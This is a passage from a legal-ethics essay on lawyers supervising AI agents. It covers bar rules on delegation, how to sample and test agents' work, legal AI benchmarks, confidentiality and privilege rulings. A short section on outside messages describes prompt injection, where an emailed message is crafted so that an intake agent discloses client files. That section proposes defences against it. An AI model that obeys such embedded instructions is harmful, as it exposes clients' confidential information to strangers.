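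Suppose the buyer's lawyer tells the agent to seek a price reduction of between $400,000 and $600,000 and lets it exchange emails with the seller's lawyer overnight. Florida would presumably forbid this, assuming that bargaining over a purchase counts as negotiating a claim or at least requires a lawyer's judgment. In California, the lawyer could argue that setting the range and reading the emails each morning amounted to meaningful supervision and review. But the same guidance makes lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings", and California's committee did not say whether that means approving every email before the agent sends it. If it does, the agent is only drafting, and the result is close to Florida's. If review afterwards is enough, the two states differ greatly.

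A lawyer can approve even less of a deposition in advance. The lawyer could approve a list of questions, but a good examiner bases each question on the last answer. If the agent asked the questions while a lawyer sat beside it and interrupted when necessary, California might accept the arrangement and Florida would not. A separate rule of court procedure might still prevent it in either state.

Accepting an offer differs from making one because, under Rule 1.2, the client decides whether to settle a claim. A lawyer who let an agent accept a settlement within a range the client had never seen would be delegating a decision the lawyer had no right to make. *Algorithmic Ethics in an Era of Agentic AI Advocacy* therefore treats the scope of representation as a question of how to divide authority among the lawyer, client and agent.

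Intake raises a similar problem. The North Dakota and North Carolina rules would keep a paralegal from accepting a new client, and there is no obvious reason to give an agent more freedom. The Oregon State Bar wants a lawyer to interview each prospective client before going ahead, partly because the law forbids soliciting people who are too distressed to choose a lawyer sensibly. A person might notice distress that a chatbot would miss. The committee does allow trained staff, instead of a lawyer, to review the chatbot's conversations for signs that it has created a lawyer-client relationship.

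### Are fixed lines worth having?

A fixed ban on delegating certain tasks is easier to enforce than a requirement of meaningful supervision. If Florida adopts its proposal, a regulator who learns that an agent took a deposition will not need to ask how closely the lawyer supervised it. Under California's approach, the regulator would have to show that the supervision was not meaningful, and most of the evidence would be in the firm's own records. Lawyers also benefit from knowing in advance that a task is off limits, because a busy lawyer who is allowed to delegate it can easily persuade themselves that a quick look at a transcript counts as review.

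Clients also have an interest in which tasks lawyers may hand to agents. Someone who hires a lawyer to negotiate a claim probably expects a person to do it, and cannot easily tell how much of the work an agent did. A ban on handing over such work protects that expectation even if the client never asks, but it also stops clients who would prefer an agent, perhaps because it costs less, from choosing one. Requiring the client's informed consent instead would let clients choose either, though people in the middle of a lawsuit may agree to whatever their lawyer proposes.

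Florida's proposal is also less clear than examples such as depositions suggest. Activities that call for a lawyer's own judgment are no easier to identify than meaningful supervision. For example, choosing which argument to put first in a brief calls for judgment, and an agent that drafts the brief will make that choice unless someone has told it the order. The State Bar of California notes that agents may sequence legal steps and prioritise issues, and so shape strategy that the lawyer should decide. A list of forbidden tasks would not cover these choices, because the agent makes them while doing work that every bar permits.

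Whether a fixed limit on delegation becomes outdated depends on the reason for it. If Florida forbids agents to take depositions because they would do it badly, the rule will need revision when they can do it well. The Florida Bar described generative AI as "still in its infancy" in January 2024, and less than three years later it was drafting a second opinion for a different kind of system. If the reason is that a witness or an opponent should face someone who answers to a regulator, it will still apply when the software improves. The North Dakota list has lasted better than a list of skills would have, because it reserves responsibility to the lawyer and places few limits on who does the underlying work.

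The other serious objection is that a ban on lawyers' agents might push people who cannot afford a lawyer towards less supervised help. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) lists expanded access to legal services among the promises of these tools. An agent that could negotiate a tenant's arrears with a landlord under light supervision might make it worthwhile for a lawyer to take a case worth a few hundred dollars. If the rules require the lawyer to conduct every exchange personally, the tenant may well get no lawyer. The tenant can still ask a general-purpose chatbot what to write to the landlord, but then no lawyer is responsible for the answer.

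The New York State Bar Association has suggested an order for adopting AI. Its *Report and Recommendations on Artificial Intelligence and Access to Justice in 2025* (2026) drew on a statewide survey and a public hearing. According to the association's *New Guidelines for Using AI To Aid Civil Legal Service Organizations*, the report advises legal aid groups to begin with internal work such as research, drafting and administration. Services that deal directly with clients should come later, with a clear policy and an emphasis on human oversight. This advice is cautious but does not permanently rule out any task. For chatbots in general, the New York State Bar Association (2026) has also supported a bill against AI systems that impersonate licensed professionals, with a requirement that operators clearly tell users they are dealing with a chatbot.

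The most sensible rule would probably combine the two approaches. An agent would need a lawyer's prior approval for the few acts that commit a client or a firm in ways that are hard to undo, such as accepting a new client, agreeing to a settlement or making statements to a court. This flat requirement would be clear enough to enforce and would not depend on how capable the agent was. For other work, including most advice and negotiation, the amount of review could vary with the risk. Florida's ban on negotiation therefore seems too broad, because it treats proposals that either side can still reject like a binding agreement.

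### Places that draw the line elsewhere

Colorado licenses some nonlawyers to do defined legal work on their own. According to Colorado Legal Regulation's *Rules that Apply to Lawyers Working with Licensed Legal Paraprofessionals*, these paraprofessionals follow their own conduct rules, modelled on those for lawyers. When they work outside their licensed scope, they count as paralegals, and the lawyer must comply with Rules 5.3 and 5.5. Helping with a criminal defence is outside that scope, and so is a divorce in which the spouses dispute whether they had a common-law marriage. The same paraprofessional can therefore need a supervisor for some divorces but not others. Colorado can set such detailed limits because paraprofessionals, unlike AI agents, have a licence that they can lose for exceeding them.

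Utah went further in 2020, when its supreme court opened a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which approved companies may offer legal services that the ordinary rules would forbid. Nonlawyers or software can provide these services, in some cases with no lawyer involved. A court-created office assesses each applicant's risk of harming consumers, and companies must report data on their services and on complaints. In the first years there were few complaints of harm for the number of services provided, but complaints are likely to understate the harm because people who receive bad legal advice often do not know it.

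Arizona's reform of law firm ownership has limited relevance to delegation. Since 2021 the state has licensed "alternative business structures", law firms that nonlawyers may own in whole or in part. Each must appoint a compliance lawyer, and the state had issued more than a hundred licences by 2025, including one to an arm of the accounting firm KPMG. The reform may bring in money to build agents, but lawyers in these firms must still supervise nonlawyers and may not assist unauthorized practice.

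England has a narrower monopoly on legal work than any American state. Anyone there may give legal advice for money, and the law reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most English law firms, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm to provide its services through AI. The firm's software prepares letters and court documents to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. At launch it charged as little as £2 for a letter asking a debtor to pay.

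The regulator checked how the firm would review the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system may not propose case law, because of the risk of hallucinations, and it may not take any step without the client's approval. Named solicitors remain accountable for what it produces. The ban on case law is a fixed rule based on the software's weaknesses in 2025, but it probably hinders the firm little, since small debt claims seldom depend on precedent.

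Unlike California's, the approval requirement relies on the client, who knows whether the debtor has paid but may not notice a legal mistake. A Florida firm could offer much of the same service if a lawyer reviewed the documents, but under the Bar's proposal a lawyer would have to take over as soon as the debtor offered to pay half.

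## Testing the agent before relying on it

The duty of competence requires a lawyer to know something about how well an agent performs before letting it do even a permitted task. ABA Opinion 512 calls for a "reasonable understanding" of what the particular tool can and cannot do. The lawyer need not be an AI expert and may "draw on the expertise of others", such as a consultant or a colleague who knows the product.

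According to guidance from the State Bar of California, understanding an agent includes knowing how much autonomy it has, when it may act without a prompt, which data it can reach and how it commonly fails. A partner in the twelve-lawyer firm should therefore know whether the intake agent can send an email by itself, and whether the agent reads a badly scanned lease as reliably as a clean one. The supplier's manual should cover the first point, but probably not the second. Intake is a different kind of task from reading leases, so it needs its own assessment even if the agent handles the leases well.

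In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) argues that duties like these presuppose evidence that hardly exists. Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, reviewed the state's court rules, bar reports and training materials on AI. These documents repeatedly tell lawyers to understand their tools and advise legal aid groups to track their own error rates, but offer almost no figures. Hiring an expert doesn't solve the problem, because the expert has no settled body of evidence to consult either. To decide how far to rely on a tool, a lawyer needs to know how often it fails at the task, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them, but most studies measure only how often it fails.

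### Checking a sample of the leases

Opinion 512 suggests a test that a firm can run itself. In its example, a lawyer who wants AI to summarise many long contracts first tries the tool on a subset of them. If the lawyer finds those summaries accurate, the lawyer may not need to read every contract. The opinion does not suggest a size for the subset, but the size largely determines what the test can prove.

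Suppose the agent has summarised all 2,000 leases. A lawyer reads 60 of the leases in full, chosen at random, and finds no errors in their summaries. If a share *p* of all the summaries is faulty, the chance of finding no errors in 60 is about (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 4.9%. The lawyer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no more than about 4.9%, which still allows for about 97 faulty summaries among the 2,000.

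Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at roughly 3/*n* for a sample of *n* documents. The exact bound is the value of *p* that makes (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *np* is roughly 3. The shortcut gives 5% for 60 leases and 1% for 300, but it works only if the lawyer finds no errors. With two faulty summaries in 300, the estimated error rate is about 0.7%, and the upper bound rises to 2.1%.

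| Leases checked | Faulty summaries found | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Faulty summaries in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | up to about 97 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | up to about 20 |
| 300 | 2 | 2.1% | up to about 42 |

These figures are slightly too high because they don't account for the lawyer having already read part of a fixed pile. After 300 clean leases, the exact maximum is 18 faulty summaries, not 20.

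At half an hour per lease, checking 60 takes 30 hours and checking 300 takes 150, compared with 1,000 hours to read them all. But neither sample can rule out a handful of faulty summaries. To be 95% confident that fewer than five are faulty, the lawyer would have to check about 900 leases without finding an error. If losing any one of the largest tenants would spoil the purchase, the lawyer would do better to read those tenants' leases in full and sample the rest.

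The arithmetic also holds only if the lawyer chooses the leases at random. The first 60 in the folder might all come from one building and use the same standard form, so checking them would tell the lawyer little about the others. Even a random sample can miss a rare clause. If forty leases share an unusual termination clause and the agent misreads every one, the true error rate is 2%, but a random sample of 60 has about a 29% chance of containing none of the forty. The lawyer can reduce this risk by sorting the leases by form and checking a few of each, in addition to the random sample.

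National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) criticises the committee's example for ignoring how representative the subset is and the consequences of missing a provision. It adds that the supplier might change the model, or the software that reads the documents, between the test and the real review. A lawyer can largely avoid this last problem by running the agent on all the leases first and then drawing the sample from the finished summaries. An earlier trial is still useful for improving the instructions. But a firm that has adjusted its instructions until the agent gets fifty leases right needs fresh leases to measure the error rate, because the adjustments may not work on other leases.

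Williams doubts that lawyers can use sampling to test generative AI as they do with electronic discovery software, which searches a large collection of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. Courts have accepted that software for over a decade because lawyers can measure its accuracy on samples. Sampling works there because the collection is fixed, a person can establish the right answer for a sample with reasonable effort, and the law tolerates some rate of error. A brief, by contrast, is a single piece of writing, checking it thoroughly may take as long as writing it, and even one invented case is unacceptable.

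Reviewing the leases is closer to electronic discovery, especially if the firm asks a narrow question. A lawyer can mark the agent right or wrong on whether a tenant may end the lease early and which page contains that provision. A free-form summary is harder to mark because two lawyers may disagree about what it should have included. Whether a 1% error rate is good enough is partly the buyer's decision, so the lawyer should tell the buyer how many leases a person read.

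### Whether a good record justifies lighter checking

The ABA's committee also conceded, more controversially, that a tool designed for legal practice, or one used for a discrete task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on its results. The Mississippi Bar copied this passage into its Opinion 267 and told lawyers to "trust but verify".

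The ABA's opinion also cites a study that gives this concession little support. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, on more than 200 legal queries. These products search a legal database, then have a language model write an answer from the results. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a point, and by that definition the products hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately, and Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately.

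The legal products hallucinated less than GPT-4, the general-purpose model in the comparison, so the committee had some reason to distinguish them. The researchers chose their queries partly to expose weaknesses, so the rate for ordinary questions may have been lower. Still, even 17% is far too high for a lawyer to skip checking the answers.

National Law Review also considers the concession inconsistent with the rest of the opinion, because the committee calls generative AI "a rapidly moving target" yet lets lawyers rely on past experience with it. The Review argues that experience may guide how a lawyer uses a tool but should never reduce the checking of citations, quotations and holdings.

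Later research mostly supports the critics. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested products that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing the laws of all fifty states. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. Westlaw's product got 58% right and LexisNexis's got 64%. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw's product reported too many laws, including 596 that did not match the answer key, while LexisNexis's reported too few, finding only 29% of the laws in the key.

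In a further test, LexisNexis's product also changed 12 of its 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty. It was 83% accurate with three states and 66% accurate with fifty. Good results on small comparisons would therefore have misled a lawyer about how far to trust it with a large one.

The answer key, which lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months compiling, itself contained mistakes. Some of the same academics had helped build a research tool. Where its answers differed from the key, the academics read the statutes and found 135 provisions that the government lawyers had missed. Correcting for these raised the tool's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The academics did not correct the commercial products' scores in the same way, though a partial check suggested that most of Westlaw's extra findings were indeed wrong. A firm that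 tests its agent against a lawyer's reading of fifty leases should likewise reread the lease wherever the two differ.

Lawyers have had similar trouble in practice. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described asking the Westlaw and LexisNexis assistants whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The assistants gave plausible answers and cited real cases, but the cases did not support the points they were cited for. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), in October 2026 a federal court was reviewing filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

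Whether an AI product was designed for lawyers may matter less than it did in 2024. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* reports that three legal research products and ChatGPT scored within four points of one another. The largest vendors did not take part, as Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. 'The Big Players Didn't Play'* points out, so the result may not apply to the products most lawyers use.

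The concession is reasonable for generating ideas, because a lawyer can easily discard a bad one. It seems wrong for legal research. Experience is evidence only if the lawyer checked the answers at the time, and someone who has used a tool for a year without noticing a mistake may not have checked. Few lawyers check enough answers to learn much. Even twenty verified answers without a mistake are consistent with an error rate of almost 14%.

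### What recent tests of agents found

The studies of Westlaw and LexisNexis tested products that answer a question. In 2026 researchers began publishing larger tests of agents that carry out legal work over many steps. For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers wrote 413 research questions with model answers, each of which took about four hours of lawyers' time. In one question, a Virginia haulage company wants to stop paying rent on two refrigerated trailers that broke down shortly before their manufacturer went bankrupt. The agents could search the web and a database of court opinions for up to three hours. An answer passed only if it met every requirement the lawyers had listed and its citations were valid.

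The best of thirteen models, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the questions. With partial credit it scored 85.4%, so a typical answer was mostly right but incomplete. But across all the models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the most important requirements, such as the central legal conclusion. The agents did worst when they had to reconcile multiple or conflicting authorities, which lawyers often have to do in a contested brief.

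Longer searches did not make answers more reliable. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 searches and other tool calls per question, compared with 29 for Claude Opus 4.8, but passed only 15.5% of the time. On the trailer question, Kimi K2.6 met every legal requirement but failed because it cited no authority. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid authorities but missed one required point.

Scores had improved by November, when Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) leaderboard with 55.8%. The leaderboard also shows why a lawyer should test an agent again for each new task and after each update. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 80% of the health law questions but only 14% of the family law questions, although each group had at most thirty questions. Its overall score was 48.1%, while the newer GPT-6 Sol scored 28.9%. A firm whose supplier had switched to the newer model would have received an agent that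 was much worse at legal research.

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, has published a test that more closely resembles the lease review. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) explains that in each task, the agent receives an instruction and a client's documents and must produce work for a lawyer to review. One task is to read the contracts of a company for sale and report which ones restrict a change of ownership. According to Harvey's figures, as reported by Blockchain News (2026), the best model in May fully completed 7.1% of more than 1,200 tasks, which averaged about 62 requirements each.

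Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 unpublished tasks and gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, released in November, has the top score, 20.8%. This score is hard to compare with the figure from May because the tasks and scoring differ. In Vals AI's separate run of Harvey's test, *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon came first with 27.1%.

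Astra for Law 6.2 met 94.4% of the individual requirements and produced only about three material hallucinations per hundred tasks. If these tasks have about as many requirements as Harvey's original ones, its average report still lacks three or four things a lawyer would expect. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met slightly more of the requirements, 96.0%, but averaged 168 material hallucinations per hundred tasks. A lawyer who compared the two only on completeness would therefore choose the one that hallucinates far more often.

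The best agents have therefore become much better at avoiding invention than omission, at least when they work from documents they have been given. But omissions are harder for lawyers to catch. As Williams explains, a lawyer can look up an invented case that appears in a report, but nothing in the report points to what it leaves out. To find an omission, the lawyer has to repeat some of the agent's work.

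Neither test includes a comparable score for people, so these pass rates do not show that agents are worse than junior lawyers. The Labor Department's lawyers had months to work and still overlooked 135 provisions, and the comparison described by Briefly found AI at least as accurate as the lawyers. The marking is also less certain than a percentage suggests. Three lawyers who marked the same answers for Drozdov and colleagues agreed on only 83.4% of the individual points. *JudgmentBench* (2026) found no settled method for evaluating legal AI. A firm can reasonably use the published scores to decide which agents to try, but not to decide how much of an agent's work to leave unchecked.

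### Testing the brief writer and the intake agent

For the brief, the firm could give the agent legal questions that its lawyers have already researched for the same court. Checking that each cited case exists is not enough. In the Stanford researchers' trials, one Lexis+ AI answer applied an abortion standard from a real Supreme Court case that the Court had overruled in 2022. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes testing whether the cited authority supports each important claim for the right jurisdiction, date and stage of the case. The firm should also note any authorities that its lawyers found and the agent missed.

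Researchers have studied intake far less. Williams recounts how the general counsel of a legal aid organisation, testifying in New York, asked how well AI can communicate with clients and conduct intake, and had to turn to medical studies for evidence.

The twelve-lawyer firm could first test the agent with invented emails from prospective clients. One might have a filing deadline on Friday, another might live in a state where none of the firm's lawyers can practise, and a third might want to sue an existing client. The firm should send each email several times, because the agent may answer the same message differently on another day. This test can expose serious faults, but it cannot give a meaningful error rate, because invented emails are not a random sample of real ones. To estimate the error rate, the firm could have the agent draft replies to real enquiries for a few weeks, with a lawyer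 reading every draft before it goes out. If the firm receives twenty enquiries a day, ten working days without a bad draft would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 1.5%, or roughly three bad replies every two weeks.

Suppliers are better placed than a small firm to do most of this testing. Williams wants shared benchmarks that report failure rates for each task and type of error, along with the tool's version, the jurisdiction and the kind of documents used. Results from clean text, for example, may not carry over to a 500-page scan. Williams also wants software that would let a firm run tests on its own files without a data scientist. Until these exist, a firm can at least ask which tasks the supplier has tested, on which version, and whether the supplier will give notice before changing the model.

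Those questions remain even if the agent has a security certificate. New York's court system approves AI tools for its judges and staff, but Williams notes that approval means a product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits a particular legal task. The firm needs assurance on both points. It needs the security assurance first, because testing the agent on real leases puts the buyer's documents into the supplier's system before anyone knows whether the agent works well.

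## Protecting client information the agent can reach

A firm can start testing an agent on invented leases, which disclose nothing about the buyer, but it eventually has to give the agent the real ones. Rule 1.6 requires reasonable efforts to protect the client information in them, and the firm does most of that work before the agent opens the first file.

### Vetting the supplier

ABA Opinion 512 tells all lawyers to read and understand the terms of use and privacy policy of any generative AI tool they use, or to consult someone who has, so that they know who can see what they enter. This step is easy to miss because, as the State Bar of California notes, a person may accept the terms by using the product. An associate who pastes a lease into a free chatbot for a summary may have agreed to terms that nobody at the firm has read.

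The lawyer should ask separately whether the supplier keeps client information and whether it uses that information to train, or adjust, the model. A supplier might promise never to train on a firm's documents but still keep copies for a month in case it needs to investigate abuse. A hacker could steal those copies, or a court could order the supplier to produce them. The Oregon State Bar suggests checking that the supplier always encrypts client information, keeps it out of training and stores each client's information separately.

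Oregon's committee also warns that client information may reach other companies whose software the product uses, even if the seller's policies don't mention them. For the lease review, the firm might contract with a legal software company that uses one supplier's AI model, another's servers and a third's program for turning scans into text. The firm should find out who these suppliers are and whether each has accepted the same restrictions.

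The ABA's committee took the remaining steps largely from older opinions on cloud storage. The supplier should have an enforceable obligation to keep client information confidential and to notify the firm of a breach or a legal demand for that information, so that the lawyer can warn the client or contest the demand. The lawyer should also check what happens to the data when the contract ends and whether the supplier limits its liability, because a low limit, such as a year's subscription fees, makes the promise of confidentiality much weaker.

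### When the client has to consent

Under Opinion 512, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the representation into a "self-learning" tool, one that uses what people enter to develop later answers. The opinion warns that one client's information might reappear in an answer to somebody else. A lawyer who uses the same tool to generate ideas, without entering client information, does not need consent.

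The lawyer has to explain to the client why they want to use the tool, which kinds of information it would receive, how others might use that information against the client, and how the tool would help. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough, because a client who signs it on the first day, perhaps before the firm has chosen a tool, learns none of this. The buyer, for instance, would want to know that the leases reveal every tenant's rent and that rival bidders might use the same product.

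The committee did not exempt tools that only one firm uses. Suppose the twelve-lawyer firm hires an associate who used to represent the seller of the buildings. The firm would set up an ethical wall to keep the associate away from the buyer's file. If the associate later asks the firm's own self-learning tool about property prices, the answer might draw on the buyer's documents. Other lawyers at the firm could also use one client's secrets to help another without realising where the information came from.

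The 2024 opinion from Florida's committee, as The Florida Bar summarises it, recommends that lawyers get informed consent before using any third-party program that would receive confidential information, whether or not the program learns from it. According to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles, the opinion also suggests that an in-house tool may reduce the concern. Florida is therefore stricter than the ABA about outside tools that don't learn from the information they receive, but less strict about in-house tools that do.

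The ABA's position on outside tools is also looser than in its 2008 opinion, which required the client's informed consent for typical outsourcing. If an outside tool does not learn from the data it receives, Opinion 512 treats it more like a file-storage company, which a firm can ordinarily use without the client's consent. That makes sense if nobody at the supplier normally reads the documents, but it is harder to defend if the contract lets the supplier's staff review them.

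Opinion 512 still fits many consumer accounts, whose terms often allow training unless the user opts out. It fits business products less well, because their suppliers commonly promise not to train on customers' data. Most models also learn only when developers periodically retrain them, not during a conversation. Even with such a promise, a lawyer may still need the client's consent, because an agent can carry information from one matter to another without any training, by searching the firm's whole document store or by saving notes from an earlier task.

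California's test covers these risks better. A lawyer there needs informed consent before entering confidential information into a product that "may present material risks to confidentiality or security", whether the risk comes from training, careless storage or something else. The lawyer must also follow any client instructions that restrict the use of AI, so a client can refuse a tool that the bar would permit.

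### Standing access and outside messages

An agent with standing access to a firm's systems chooses which files to open, whereas a lawyer using a chatbot chooses which text to paste into it. The State Bar of California's *Agenda Item 6.3* cites agents' access to email, client files and other internal systems as the reason for expanding the confidentiality section of the 2026 guidance. The guidance warns that a badly configured agent may disclose information across matters or expose privileged material, and tells lawyers to "carefully evaluate and limit" what it can reach.

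For the twelve-lawyer firm, this means giving its agent separate access for each of its three jobs. The lease review needs a folder of leases, the brief needs one case file and a legal database, and intake needs its own mailbox and a way to check names for conflicts of interest. None of these jobs requires the firm's whole email archive, although connecting the archive may be the quickest way to set the agent up.

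An agent can also breach an ethical wall. Document systems usually enforce a wall through each user's permissions, so an agent running on the managing partner's account may be able to read files on both sides. If it then answers questions from anyone in the firm, it can disclose information to the lawyers the wall is meant to screen. The agent should have no more access than the person asking the question.

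Messages from outside the firm create a further risk. An agent cannot always distinguish its written instructions from the text of the emails and documents it reads, so somebody could send the firm a message written to make the agent disclose client information it can reach. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and no supplier has a complete defence against it. A receptionist can also be tricked, but would probably be suspicious of a stranger's email giving orders about another client's file.

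The intake agent could be tricked into leaking client information because it reads strangers' messages, can open client files and can send email. Removing any one of these abilities would greatly reduce the harm a malicious message could do. Intake requires reading strangers' messages, so the firm should remove the agent's access to client files and have a person check what it sends.

In California, a lawyer must not let an agent transmit client information outside the firm autonomously "without appropriate safeguards and human review". The restriction covers data transfers as well as emails and court filings, so a lawyer who reads the agent's outgoing emails may not have satisfied it. The agent might also send a lease to an outside translation service, for example.

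Intake also brings in information the firm may not want. Under Rule 1.18, lawyers owe confidentiality to people who consult them but never become clients, and the Oregon State Bar applies this to what those people tell a chatbot. Suppose a tenant in one of the buildings writes to the firm about a dispute over the sale, and the agent asks for all the details. The firm may then learn enough that it has to stop representing the buyer. The agent should check the tenant's name for conflicts before asking for anything else.

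### Confidential files from the other side

In a lawsuit, the firm will also hold confidential material from its opponent. Courts often issue protective orders that limit what each side may do with the other's material, and in 2026 several judges applied these limits to AI.

*Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a December ruling in *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a trademark case in which the defendant represented himself. Tillman gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, access to a folder containing Airbnb's confidential files. He had not first certified in writing that the tool had certain safeguards for deletion, access and security, as the protective order required. He argued that he had never uploaded anything because the files stayed on his own drive, though he conceded that Codex had reviewed an expert's report. The magistrate judge ruled that giving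 the agent access counted as submitting the files to it and that Tillman had violated the order.

The ruling interprets one order and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is sound. An agent on a laptop typically sends the text of the files it opens to a model on the supplier's servers, so it matters little where the originals are stored. If the twelve-lawyer firm connects the agent to a shared drive, it could breach a protective order in a case the agent was never supposed to work on.

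Other judges have restricted which AI tools can be used. According to the Florida Bar Business Law Section, a federal court in Colorado required a litigant in *Morgan v. V2X* to identify the AI tool used with confidential information. It also barred entering that information into consumer platforms that lacked specific contractual safeguards. *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) reports a broader order that barred using "open-loop" AI, meaning tools that may retain or reuse what people enter, with any material the parties exchanged. Smith writes for Everlaw, which sells closed software for handling such material and so benefits from orders like this one.

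These orders are firmer than the ethics opinions because a judge can enforce them directly. They also give the firm a reason to store each case's files separately, since an agent that is acceptable in one lawsuit may be forbidden in another.

### Does AI destroy privilege?

Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice out of evidence. Work-product protection is separate and covers material prepared for litigation. Sharing a privileged communication with an outsider can waive the privilege, so lawyers have asked whether an AI supplier counts as an outsider.

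In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026), a federal trial judge in Manhattan, allowed prosecutors to see defendant Heppner's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Talking to AI Could Talk You Out of Attorney-Client Privilege* (Syracuse, Goldrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exchanges failed every element of the test for attorney-client privilege. Claude was not a lawyer. The exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic warned users in its terms that it collected what they entered for training. Heppner was not seeking legal advice from a lawyer, and Claude disclaimed giving any. Work product protection also failed, because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction and the exchanges did not reflect their strategy.

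Syracuse and colleagues note that the AI company can still "hear" what a customer enters even when the customer pays for a private version, and they read *Heppner* broadly, as holding that this access destroys privilege. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues more narrowly that the court applied ordinary privilege rules and did not hold that using AI automatically waives anything. Venable's reading is more convincing because lawyers have long sent privileged messages through email providers whose staff could technically read them, and clients have not normally lost privilege for that reason alone. A lawyer using a business product under a confidentiality agreement is also in a very different position from a defendant using a chatbot on his own under consumer terms.

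Rakoff also considered what would have happened if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. Under the *Kovel* doctrine, named after a 1961 case about an accountant working for a law firm, privilege can cover a professional who helps a lawyer give legal advice. According to Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026), the judge wrote that Claude "might arguably" have functioned like such a professional and acted as the lawyer's agent, assuming confidentiality. The remark concerned facts that were not before the court, and it leaves open whether an AI tool used at a lawyer's direction has the same status as a human agent.

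An AI agent may fit *Kovel* less well than an accountant does. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* argues that the lawyer's direction must be genuine and documented, and that the lawyer "must be directing every step". A lawyer who directed every step would not really be using an agent. Courts don't expect a lawyer to direct every calculation an accountant makes, so it would be reasonable to require only that the lawyer define the agent's task and its legal purpose. Until a court adopts that standard, a lawyer should write down the task and its purpose before the agent starts.

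If AI is instead treated as a tool, no outsider has received anything. A federal court in Michigan moved in this direction in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, on the same day that Rakoff announced his ruling from the bench. The plaintiff had represented herself and used ChatGPT. The court described such programs as tools rather than persons and kept her material protected as work product. Syracuse and colleagues explain that a party waives that protection only by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. Disclosure to any outsider is enough to endanger attorney-client privilege, so a lawyer using an agent to prepare a case can more safely rely on work product protection.

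Neither protection covers everything a legal team enters into an AI system. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a case in which an expert witness's team used AI prompts to choose the documents she would review. The federal rules require a party to disclose the basis for an expert's opinions, and the judge held that this included the prompts, but no complete record of them existed. So a firm that makes its supplier delete everything immediately protects its clients' secrets but may lose records that a court later requires.

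*Heppner* matters more for what clients do on their own. The buyer might paste the firm's lease report into a chatbot to get a shorter version, and a contract between the firm and its own supplier wouldn't protect that copy. Robert reports that Florida's proposed opinion says lawyers should warn clients that the prompts, files and chat histories they create with a third-party provider may not be privileged. The best time for this warning is the first meeting, because a client who forwards a chatbot's summary to the lawyer has already shared the original with the chatbot.

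### Recording meetings

Agents that record and transcribe meetings send confidential conversations to a supplier and create a record that an opponent may ask for. A December 2025 opinion from the New York City Bar Association's ethics committee requires lawyers to obtain a client's consent before recording. National Law Review explains that this applies even in states where the law allows one party to record without telling the other. The committee based the requirement on lawyers' duty not to deceive. A lawyer who knows that a client is using an AI tool to record should explain the disadvantages.

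The New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2026-2* (August 2026) covers recording, transcribing and summarising conversations with non-clients, such as witnesses and opposing lawyers. Lawyers may do this with permission, according to Law360's *NYCBA Cautions Against Recording Nonclient Calls*, but the association's committee cautioned that lawyers often have good reasons not to.

A transcript may be easier for an opponent to obtain than a lawyer's notes. Courts strongly protect notes of a witness interview because they show what the lawyer thought was important, while a full transcript mostly shows what the witness said. 2Civility, the website of an Illinois commission on lawyers' professionalism, also warns that clients who are being recorded may hold back sensitive details that are crucial to their case.

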